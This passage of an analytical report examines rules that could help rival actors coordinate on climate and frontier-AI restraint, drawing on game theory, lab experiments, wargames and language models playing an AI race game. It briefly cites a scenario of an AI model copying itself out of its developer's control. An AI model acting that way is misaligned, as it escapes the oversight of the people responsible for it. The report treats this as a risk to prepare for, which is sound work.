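| Tailored | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| Uniform | 82% | 83% | 52% |

(Investment is a percentage of the best total for the group. The participation figures are from the version with enforcement.)

Tailored negotiations did badly mainly because only 43% ended in agreement. Those that succeeded produced commitments averaging 87% of the best level. When all four players had the same payoffs, tailored commitments did as well as uniform ones, with investment of 58% and 57% respectively. So a uniform number seems to help mainly because it gives players with different payoffs something obvious to agree on.

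Most players joined, even though a player could still earn more by staying out. If all four commit to 75, A ends with 245, but if A stays out and the others commit to 80 each, A ends with 296. Schmidt and Ockenfels had expected many to join, because earlier experiments found that people often cooperate when others do, even when it leaves them somewhat worse off.

Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, tested two rules in a setting closer to real diplomacy. At six one-day conferences, 120 student delegates represented nine countries and the European Union. At each conference, countries in one committee set their own binding cuts to meet a shared goal, while those in the other negotiated a uniform carbon price. Over the years 2030 to 2050, emissions fell by an average of about 5% when countries set their own cuts and 20% when they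 negotiated a carbon price. The difference was statistically significant only for 2050.

The carbon price also won more support, with 93% of countries voting for the final text compared with 80% in the other committees. The researchers had expected the opposite. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia often offered their votes in return for a lower price, because a high price elsewhere would hurt their fuel exports whether they joined or not. The rules also imposed a carbon charge at the border, so the uniform price may not fully explain the results.

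Neither experiment shows that negotiators would choose a uniform rule, because both began with the meta-level agreement already in place. Schmidt and Ockenfels imposed the rule on their players, and the price committees' instructions said that countries had already agreed to use a common price. Negotiators could find it hard to agree on a uniform rule because it doesn't benefit everyone equally. If all four players in Munich invest 75, C gains 165 and A gains 45, so A has reason to prefer a tailored list. Delegates for India and South Africa sometimes objected to paying the same carbon price as rich countries.

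Basing the agreement on the lowest proposal also gives a reluctant participant a lot of power. Hofmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which every player had to take part. About 60% of groups raised their minimum over time to near the best level, but the rest kept it low throughout. Schmidt and Ockenfels concede that this rule would prevent any cooperation among 192 countries, and suggest starting with a few large economies.

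AI developers could use the same rule to set a waiting period before a new model helps build its successors. Each developer would name a number of days, and the lowest number would bind them all. If a developer was willing to wait 60 days as long as its rivals did too, it could say so without risk. But if one developer named zero, nobody would have to wait.

### Pledges that others review

The Paris Agreement keeps national pledges separate and relies on review to strengthen them. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested this approach with 195 students in groups of five. Each player had five chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen worth €1 each, and each chip a player contributed paid every group member €0.05. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Every chip above 50 lowered the chance of that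 loss by two percentage points. Above 50 chips, contributing a €1 chip was worth €2.25 to the group but only €0.45 to the player who gave it up.

Players chose a group target, pledged individual amounts and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded each other from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), either before contributing, between the two stages or at the end.

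Reviews raised the targets players proposed by about 13 chips out of 100, whether the review came before or after the contributions, but had much less effect on how much players gave. Groups with a review at the end contributed the most, 19% more than groups without a review, though this difference was not statistically significant. Their average chance of loss was 62%, compared with 84% in groups without a review.

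Players faced no penalty for bad grades, and a few players who gave little could ruin the result for their group. The six groups that were certain to lose had an average of 1.7 members who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, while the eleven most successful groups had almost none. Other players reduced their own contributions when they saw how little these members had given.

Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, gave reviewers the power to reject pledges. Each player in a pair had 12 units, and each unit contributed paid 0.75 to both players. Pledges took effect only if both players accepted them. In the simplest version, a rejection left both with their original 12. Contributions averaged 5.5 units, compared with 2.6 in the same game without pledges or a vote. They also held up over 20 rounds with changing partners, whereas contributions in such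 games usually decline.

If one player pledges 12, the other pledges 6, and both accept, the first player ends with 13.5 and the second with 19.5. Rejecting the pledges would lower the first player's payoff by only 1.5 and the second's by 7.5. Players who pledge the most therefore lose the least by carrying out a threat to reject. The option to reject also lets them pledge a lot without risk, since they see the other's pledge before their own becomes binding.

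The right to reject pledges increased contributions less when a rejection would leave players with different amounts. Lippert and Tremewan also tested only pairs of players. If 190 governments could each reject everyone's pledges, they would face the same problem as with consensus.

### Promises that bind only if enough others join

A conditional commitment protects its maker without a separate vote. Suppose the two developers in the opening table can sign a contract that requires both to pace, but only if both sign. If A signs and B doesn't, A can still race and get 2, instead of the 0 it would get by pacing alone. If both sign, each gets 4. If they would otherwise race, signing can't leave A worse off, so A doesn't need to be two-thirds sure that B will pace. The contract also works in the prisoner's dilemma if someone can enforce it.

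When more parties are involved, they have to decide how many must sign before a treaty takes effect. In the earlier example, ten countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 2 to every country. This time there are no trade restrictions, and the treaty takes effect once six countries have signed.

| Other countries that sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from staying out |
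|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 10 | 18 |

The minimum removes the risk of signing too early. But once six others have signed, a country does much better outside the treaty, where it benefits from their cuts and makes none of its own. So each would like to be one of the four that stay out. If countries decide in a known order, the first four can refuse and rely on the last six to sign. If they decide at the same time and none can predict who will sign, in one equilibrium each signs about a quarter of the time, and the treaty takes effect only about 2% of the time.

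A treaty that takes effect only if all ten countries sign removes this temptation. A country that stays out always gets 0, while one that signs gets 10 if all the others sign and 0 otherwise. But a single country that prefers no treaty can block it. Frontier AI has few enough developers that a pact might reasonably require all of them to sign, whereas a climate treaty with the same condition would probably never take effect.

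The parties could also avoid negotiating over the minimum number of participants. Lippert and Tremewan describe a mechanism by Reischmann and Oechssler in which each person offers to contribute if at least *k* people contribute in total. If each developer may name its own *k*, a cautious one can ask for six participants while others go ahead with three. The cautious developer can then benefit from their restraint without restraining itself, so a developer may have reason to ask for a high number even if it isn't cautious.

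### Do groups adopt rules that would help them?

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let players decide whether to create an institution that would make its members contribute everything they had. Players who stayed out could contribute as little as they liked. This tests meta-coordination quite directly, because players have to agree on the institution before it can help them.

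According to Hofmann and colleagues, institutions formed in about half of cases, and most included everyone. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2006), the working paper on the same study, shows that self-interested players could also form institutions with only some of the group as members. Kosfeld and colleagues emphasize fairness in how institutions form. Perhaps players would rather have no institution than one that lets others free-ride. In the ten-country example, the six members of the smallest effective treaty get 2 each while the four outsiders get 12. A government might reject such a treaty even though 2 is better than nothing.

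Groups agree more readily on less demanding rules. Hofmann and colleagues cite two experiments in which a large majority voted for a minimum contribution below the best level for the group. The experimenters had already set the amount, so players only had to accept or reject it. In Munich, where players had to write a tailored list themselves, most negotiations failed.

*The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019) reviews about 20 years of such experiments. It finds that many players fail to adopt the institution on offer and those players often do badly. The main barriers are the cost of the institution, any remaining incentive to free-ride and a lack of opportunities to learn. People's choices also depend on how cooperative they are and what they expect others to do, so strategic uncertainty can affect the choice of an institution as well as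 the behaviour it is meant to improve. Dannenberg and Gallier note that these barriers are common in unresolved problems such as climate change.

Cooperation tends to be higher when groups choose an institution than when someone imposes it, but letting groups choose can still produce a worse average result because some may reject the institution. Suppose that half of all groups adopt a rule and reach 90% of the best result, while the other half reject it and reach 30%. The average is 60%, so imposing the rule would be better if it brought every group to 75%. For this kind of reason, Dannenberg and Gallier decline to recommend either approach.

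Real negotiators have a harder task than these players because they must invent the institution as well as accept it. But they also have much more time to talk, and they can change a proposal that fails. The figure of one half is therefore not a forecast for a climate or AI treaty.

### Insuring whoever goes first

In an assurance game, an actor holds back from cooperating because it might be the only one to do so. Avramopoulos (2012), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, proposes that an outside insurer cover the loss from cooperating alone. His main example is internet routing, where a network pays for a more secure system when it adopts it but gets little protection until many other networks have adopted it too.

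In the opening table, a developer that paces alone gets 0. Suppose an insurer promises to pay it *s* in that case. Pacing is then the better choice if the probability that the rival will pace is above

$$\frac{2-s}{3-s}$$

The threshold is 2/3 without insurance and 1/2 if *s* is 1. If *s* is above 2, a developer should pace whatever its rival does, so both pace and the insurer never has to pay. Insuring only A may be enough. If B knows that A is insured, B can expect A to pace, and B then gets 4 by pacing and 3 by racing.

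Avramopoulos's analysis is theoretical, but the minimum-effort experiments offer it some indirect support, since nearly all players cooperated while doing so carried no risk. Most stopped when the risk returned, so the protection might have to stay in place.

Insurance doesn't work if the actors are in a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone is worth 5, B races while the insured A paces, and the insurer has to pay every time. The insurer must also be able to tell whether B has raced and to afford the payment. No ordinary insurer could compensate a company for losing a decisive race, let alone a country. A government could more plausibly guarantee a developer contracts or access to computing power if it pauses and its rivals carry on.

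Avramopoulos also proposes an election, which needs someone to enforce the players' voluntary commitments. The election therefore has the same difficulty as a conditional contract between two countries with no common authority.

### Response plans and chips that report on themselves

AI developers may have to act together before they have time to negotiate. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how different organisations would respond to one. He proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for particular scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further. Each plan would state what would trigger a response, what the organisation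 would do and what resources it had set aside.

Such a registry could reveal plans that don't fit together. Suppose company A files a promise to pause if company B pauses, and B files a promise to pause if A does. Both can keep their promises without either pausing. The registry's staff could notice this before a crisis and ask both companies to respond to the same outside signal instead.

To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power. Organisations could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. He expects resistance because vague plans preserve a company's bargaining power, and because each company would bear the cost of its own preparations while everyone shared the benefits, which is the second-order free-rider problem again.

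The climate threshold experiments he cites are weak evidence for his claim that cooperation collapses when actors are unsure how others will respond. In Barrett's theory, uncertainty about the threshold removes the incentive to contribute even for an actor that knows what the others will do. A registry would help with doubt about other actors' plans, but not with doubt about where the danger begins.

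*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses another proposal, which concerns compliance: putting a secure processor on each AI chip. The processor could restrict what the chip can do in future or prove what it has done. Inspectors would learn more from that proof than from counting the chips in a data centre.

The scheme would require states to accept the design, supervise the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and prevent anyone from stockpiling chips without the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc would then need to trust the other's processor, but each would have to trust the enclosure around both processors.

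Inspectors could also examine a random sample of finished devices. If they checked one in a thousand, a state that slipped in 1,000 compromised devices would have a 63% chance of being caught, compared with 95% for 3,000 devices and 10% for 100. Sampling is therefore better at exposing a large secret training project than a small breach. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

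They argue that a comprehensive agreement of this kind could be stable under reasonable assumptions. A state's incentive to break it depends on the state's chance of winning the race that would follow. Suppose, with invented values, that winning is worth 10, losing is worth 0 and keeping the agreement is worth 6. A state would then gain by breaking the agreement only if it had more than a 60% chance of winning. Both states can't have such good odds, though both might think they do. If the race also had a 15% chance of ending in a disaster worth −10 to each state, a state would need more than about an 88% chance of winning if no disaster happened.

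If the agreement is worth only 4, however, and there is no risk of disaster, two evenly matched states would both do better by breaking it. Verification can help by exposing a breach early, which reduces the cheat's head start and therefore its chance of winning. But it doesn't make the agreement itself more attractive to a state confident of winning an open race.

The registry and the chips are still proposals, and these odds come only from calculations. No institution has yet shown that either would work between rival states.

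### Matching the rule to the problem

The rules address different obstacles, so a rule that works well against one may be useless against another.

| What prevents agreement | Rules that could help | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of acting alone | Conditional commitments; insurance | Theory, with indirect support from experiments | Outsiders may free-ride; insurance fails in a prisoner's dilemma |
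| Dispute over terms | One common number | Two experiments that imposed the rule | The most reluctant participant sets the level |
| Dispute over procedure | Letting groups choose an institution | About half of groups succeeded in one experiment | Many groups choose nothing |
| Doubt about where danger begins | One common number | Theory only | The actors must still believe in the danger |
| Fear of cheating | A right to reject weak pledges; verification | An experiment with pairs; proposals for AI | One party can block the rest; small breaches may go unnoticed |

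The earlier example, in which ten actors know only that a threshold lies between 100 and 200 units, shows how a common number can help under uncertainty. An actor that supplies one more unit alone loses more than it gains. If a common rule makes all ten supply one more, each gives up 1 unit and its expected loss falls by 5. Every actor would then want the common number to be 20, which removes the danger. None of the experiments described here tests a uniform commitment in that situation.

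Developers could combine several of the rules, for example in a contract that takes effect only when every developer has joined, sets the same waiting period for everyone and relies on chips to check compliance. But they would first have to agree to use that combination, and a developer that expected to do better under separate pledges could refuse.

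## How can the whole process be modelled and tested?

Most of the models described so far cover one part of the process. Fudenberg and Koh's, for example, shows when two firms can keep to a common pace but not how they would come to choose it. A model of the whole process could link four stages: choosing a venue and a decision rule, agreeing on terms, joining the agreement and complying with it. The version below is only an illustration with invented numbers.

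### Four stages, solved backwards

If each of the four stages succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole process succeeds only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), although no single stage looks especially hard.

Whether an actor takes part depends on what it expects to happen later, so the calculation starts from the end. Let *G* be the actor's gain from a working agreement, *p*ₖ the chance that stage *k* succeeds, and *c*ₖ the actor's cost in that stage. The cost includes both negotiating and any restraint the actor shows in the meantime. The value of entering stage *k* is

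$$V_k = p_k V_{k+1} - c_k, \qquad V_5 = G$$

An actor should invest in a stage only if this value is above zero. Suppose *G* is 100, each stage costs 10, and each of the first three stages has an 80% chance of success. The values then depend on the chance of compliance as follows.

| Chance of compliance | Value of entering compliance | Value of entering joining | Value of entering terms | Value of entering venue and rule |
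|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 46 | 26.8 | 11.4 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 40 | 22 | 7.6 | −3.9 |

An actor that sees a 50% chance of compliance won't help set up the talks, although it would gladly negotiate terms if somebody else had set them up. It helps with this first stage only if it thinks the chance of compliance is at least about 58%. An observer who sees it refuse to discuss voting rules might conclude that it doesn't want a limit, when it does want one but expects others to cheat on it years later.

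Doubts about compliance can also reduce effort without ending it. Suppose the actor can choose its chance *e* of success in the first stage, which takes effort of 20*e*² instead of a fixed 10. Its best choice is *e* = *V*₂/40, which is 67% when the chance of compliance is 80% and 19% when it is 50%. The same drop in compliance lowers the chance that the whole process succeeds from 34% to 6%. If the talks need effort from several actors, each also has to guess how hopeful the others are.

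In practice the stages affect each other. Loose terms made the Paris Agreement easy to join. Fearon's argument implies that better enforcement can make disputes over terms worse, because a favourable deal becomes more worth holding out for. If better verification raised the chance of compliance from 80% to 95% but lowered the chance of agreeing on terms from 80% to 60%, and the other stages stayed the same, the overall chance of success would fall from 41% to 36%.

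The gain may also change. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a series of game models to include risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. In the staged model, an actor that puts compliance at 50% would restart talks if its gain rose from 100 to more than about 115.

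### What could fix the numbers?

Each quantity in the model has some evidence behind it, but none has enough for a forecast.

| Quantity | Evidence that could fix it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of settling venue and rule | Experiments on choosing institutions; records of procedural disputes | Experimenters usually supply the institution |
| Chance of agreeing on terms | Bargaining experiments; successive drafts from real talks | Governments hide what they would accept |
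| Chance of joining | Ratification records | They leave out talks that never produced a treaty |
| Chance of compliance | Inspection trials; expert judgement | No verified limit on frontier AI exists to learn from |
| Gain from agreement | Polls; expert estimates of catastrophe | Voters don't set policy, and experts disagree widely |
| Cost of restraint | Company reports of delays | There are few delays, and companies report their own |

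Treaty records can be especially misleading. Suppose governments make 100 attempts at an agreement, 30 produce a final text and 24 of those take effect. A database of treaties would show a success rate of 80%, even though only 24% of the attempts succeeded.

Expert judgement about compliance is also at an early stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reviews the literature and rates possible verification methods on effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, speed and cost. It also draws on 18 interviews in which experts were asked to point out errors and omissions or answer narrower technical questions. The ratings and interviews can help identify methods worth developing, but they don't give the probability that a state would comply.

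Half of the groups in one experiment adopted an institution, and 43% of the Munich negotiations produced a tailored list. These figures can't be multiplied to estimate an overall chance, because they come from different games with different players and neither is conditional on the other. Even if each of the four chances were known to lie between 60% and 90%, the overall chance could be anywhere from 13% to 66%.

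The model is more useful for deciding where to put effort. Raising one stage's chance of success from 40% to 50% improves the overall chance by a quarter, whereas raising another's from 80% to 90% improves it by an eighth. That favours work on the weakest stage, if the two improvements take similar effort.

### Populations that copy success

In evolutionary models, players try different strategies and imitate the more successful ones instead of calculating carefully. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to an AI race with a simulated population of 100 developers. Some always follow safety precautions, others never do, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. A developer that ignores safety moves *s* times as fast but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains.

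When the race is short, the final prize matters much more than income along the way. Let the prize, averaged over the length of a safe race, be worth 1. Two safe developers get 1/2 each, and two unsafe ones get *s*(1 − *p*)/2 each. A lone unsafe developer gets *s*(1 − *p*), while its safe rival gets nothing. When *s* is 1.5, these payoffs divide the values of *p* into four ranges.

| Chance of a setback | What the two developers face |
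|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both prefer a joint race |
| 33% to 67% | A prisoner's dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | An assurance game in which racing is risk-dominant |
| Above 78% | An assurance game in which safety is risk-dominant |

(The boundaries are 1 − 1/*s*, 1 − 1/(2*s*) and 1 − 1/(3*s*).)

Han and colleagues combine the two middle ranges into a "dilemma zone", where safe development is better for everyone but unsafe development spreads. They argue that regulation would help there, but would be unnecessary at higher risks and harmful at lower ones. However, restraint fails for different reasons in different parts of the zone. More trust could help at a risk of 70%, but not at 50%, where each developer gains by racing even if it is certain that the other will be safe.

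If the race is long enough, income earned during the race matters more than the prize, and the safe strategies do better. The right policy therefore depends on how long the race will last, which nobody knows.

These models suit large populations better than a few developers who study each other and meet. Players can't propose terms or choose a voting rule, so the models mainly cover behaviour once a race is under way. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also criticises existing work for focusing on winner-takes-all races. Shared safety testing, or an agreement to share exceptional AI profits widely, could change the incentives.

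Agent-based models can include more detail because each simulated government follows its own rule. Suppose ten countries consider a treaty. The first joins unconditionally, the second joins once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on. All ten eventually join. If the second country instead waits for two others, the first joins and nobody follows. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point about crowds in 1978. The two groups have almost identical attitudes, so a survey of average support might not distinguish them. But the result depends on rules the modeller chose, and a modeller can usually find rules that reproduce a known outcome.

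### People and language models in the same race

Experiments can check whether people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose between Safe and Unsafe development over at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe choices earned more immediately and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the experiment. Fewer Unsafe choices reduced this risk proportionally.

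If players could only be always Safe or always Unsafe, their expected earnings would be as follows.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe alone | Safe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10%, neither player prefers joint safety to a joint race. At 60%, a player should play Safe if it is at least 68% sure that its rival will, much like the developers in the opening table. At 90%, it only needs to be 3% sure.

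Yet participants chose Unsafe about equally often at 60% and 90%, contrary to the researchers' preregistered hypothesis. This may be partly because players could mix Safe and Unsafe choices. In a nine-round race at 90%, the highest risk level, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival that is always Safe has only a 10% risk of losing everything and otherwise wins the whole prize. The expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for staying Safe.

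Participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In exploratory analyses, the most reliable predictor was the rival's previous move. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, which is consistent with strategic expectations influencing their choices.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being further ahead reduced Unsafe choices, but the effect was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). For a participant who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients imply that being further ahead had little effect on Unsafe choices or even increased them.

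Fernández Domingos and Han then fitted an evolutionary model with four strategies to the results. It reproduced the general pattern, but the best fit required frequent random changes of strategy and very weak selection, so that higher earnings gave a strategy little advantage. With stronger selection, the model's predictions are very different from what people did. It predicts Unsafe play 98% of the time when the risk is 60%, and 2% of the time when the risk is 90%.

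Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the seven models they compared ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of choices were distributed differently. An algorithm sorted 87% of the players' games into eleven common patterns. People's games appeared in all eleven. Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two of them, and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none.

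The researchers also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. This model wasn't among the seven compared with people. Larger models may track the race much better, but a model can produce a plausible series of moves without following the game.

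The labels also affected the model's play. In another test, the researchers replaced Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and set the race in different stories. Six of the stories changed the model's play when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe, although the game was the same. Pham and colleagues treat this as a warning rather than a firm result, partly because the model had failed the comprehension test.

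Negotiations between language models have similar problems. In addition, copies of the same model may find the same compromise obvious because they had the same training, an advantage governments lack. Running the simulation a thousand times would measure the model's habits more precisely but would not show that governments share them. *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark in which language-model agents negotiate over trade in an anonymised setting, disclaims any use for real policy recommendations. Such simulations are still useful for finding loopholes in a draft procedure before people try it.

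### Rehearsing a crisis

Wargames use people with relevant experience, who can invent options that a modeller left out. Girven, of the research organisation RAND, reports that his team has run 52 two-hour exercises on crises related to AGI, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have already reached it and asks the US government for support. Across six runs, participants repeatedly needed credible technical verification and a way for the government to work with frontier developers.

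Girven describes the purpose of the exercises as preparedness, not prediction. They also cover only the American side. According to RAND, participants play a committee of senior officials that advises the administration on how to respond. The exercises can show what American officials would want to know before making an offer, but not whether the Chinese government would accept it. A game about meta-coordination would need separate teams for both governments and the companies, and it would have to start without an agreed procedure.

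Even a well-designed game provides limited evidence if it is run only a few times. If no team reached an agreement in six runs, the true chance of agreement could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. Running the same scenario many times, with and without a particular rule, would reveal more about that rule's effect than running many different scenarios once or twice.

### A checklist for tragedies

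Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proposes a way to diagnose coordination failures without simulating them. The working paper argues that the race to build AI has the same structure as the competition that stops firms from turning higher productivity into shorter working hours. A "structural tragedy" meets five conditions:

- Several independent actors make their own decisions.
- Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
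- Seeking an advantage pays more whatever the others do.
- All would be better off if all showed restraint.
- Structural barriers prevent enforcement.

Dasdan proves that, under these conditions, seeking an advantage is the only equilibrium and the failure persists. The proof of the equilibrium is sound because the third and fourth conditions describe a many-player prisoner's dilemma. The persistence follows almost by definition, since the fifth condition assumes that no remedy can be enforced.

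The classification is less reliable. All ten cases in Dasdan's comparison, including climate change and AI, meet all five conditions, so the comparison doesn't show that the checklist can tell a structural tragedy from another kind of failure. Bank runs, for instance, shouldn't meet the third condition, because a depositor who is sure nobody else will withdraw does best to leave the money in the bank. Dasdan says depositors gain by withdrawing "if others might withdraw", which describes an assurance game.

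His treatment of AI has a similar problem. To support the fourth condition, that restraint would benefit even the likely winner, he argues that the danger makes the expected value of winning negative. But if winning is worth less than joint restraint, each party does better to hold back when the others do. Racing is then not always its best choice, and the third condition fails. His argument therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where trust could help.

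Dasdan also rates each condition as low, medium, high or extreme, scores these as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and takes the geometric mean. AI scores 3,981 and climate change 1,000. This is a factor of four, although he describes the difference as "orders of magnitude". The size of the difference also depends on a scale that he calls somewhat arbitrary. If each step up doubled the score instead of multiplying it by ten, AI would come out only 1.5 times as hard as climate change.

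The checklist prompts useful questions about incentives and enforcement. But because it gives each actor only two choices, it can't detect a dispute between actors who all want restraint but prefer different terms or procedures.

### Telling the explanations apart

Dasdan says that a verified voluntary pause of at least 12 months by the major AI developers would count against his framework. That is a clear test, but the absence of such a pause is weak evidence about why there is none. Suppose someone considers mistrust, disputed terms and no preference for restraint equally likely explanations, and thinks the chance of seeing no pause would be 90% under each of the first two and 95% under the third. Seeing no pause would raise the probability of the third explanation only from 33% to 35%.

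A refusal can be strong evidence about what is blocking agreement. Suppose a developer turns down a verified, binding deal on terms it proposed itself. If the chance of refusal is 10% when the obstacle is mistrust, 10% when it is disputed terms and 80% when the developer does not prefer restraint, the refusal raises the probability of the last explanation from one third to 80%. A good test changes one obstacle and leaves the others in place.

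| Change | If mistrust is the obstacle | If terms are the obstacle | If the actor doesn't want joint restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verified contract that binds only if all sign | Signs | Signs only the version it prefers | Refuses every version |
| Insurance against pacing alone | Paces | Still argues over terms | Races |
| Payment to the side that dislikes the terms | Changes little | Accepts | Refuses unless the payment outweighs the benefits of racing |
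| A rival verifiably slows down | Slows down too | May slow down, but still argues over terms | Keeps racing |

An actor in a prisoner's dilemma would sign the contract but would still race if it had only the insurance. Researchers would therefore need both tests to tell it apart from an actor that merely lacks trust.

A laboratory experiment could vary three things independently: whether a verified contract is available, whether players must choose between two rules, and whether a player earns more by racing alone than through joint restraint. With 20 pairs in each of the eight resulting versions, it would need 320 people, slightly fewer than the human AI race study. It could show how much each obstacle reduces agreement and whether a remedy for one makes another worse, but not which obstacle matters most to real governments.

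For each proposed set of terms, researchers could ask officials and company leaders in confidence what they would do if a rival paced, what they would do if it raced, and how likely they think each case is. Someone who would pace if the rival paced and race if it raced is probably held back by mistrust, whereas someone who would race either way is not. Respondents could still mislead researchers without consequence, though confidentiality would remove some of their reasons to do so.

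Pollsters could ask the public in the United States and China a similar question, telling half the respondents in each country that the other country had verifiably stopped and half that it was continuing. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second supported a limit, expectations about the rival would account for 30 points of support. If the figures were 70% and 68%, mistrust would explain very little of what respondents want.

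To gather evidence from real negotiations, researchers would need a register of attempted negotiations, including those that ended before anyone drafted a treaty. For each, it would record who proposed what, which offers the others refused, and whether the objection concerned procedure, terms or cheating. To learn how AI developers respond when a rival slows down, researchers would also need to know when each one starts and stops training. Release dates aren't enough, as the case of Google's Gemini 4 models showed. Embedded evaluators could collect this information.
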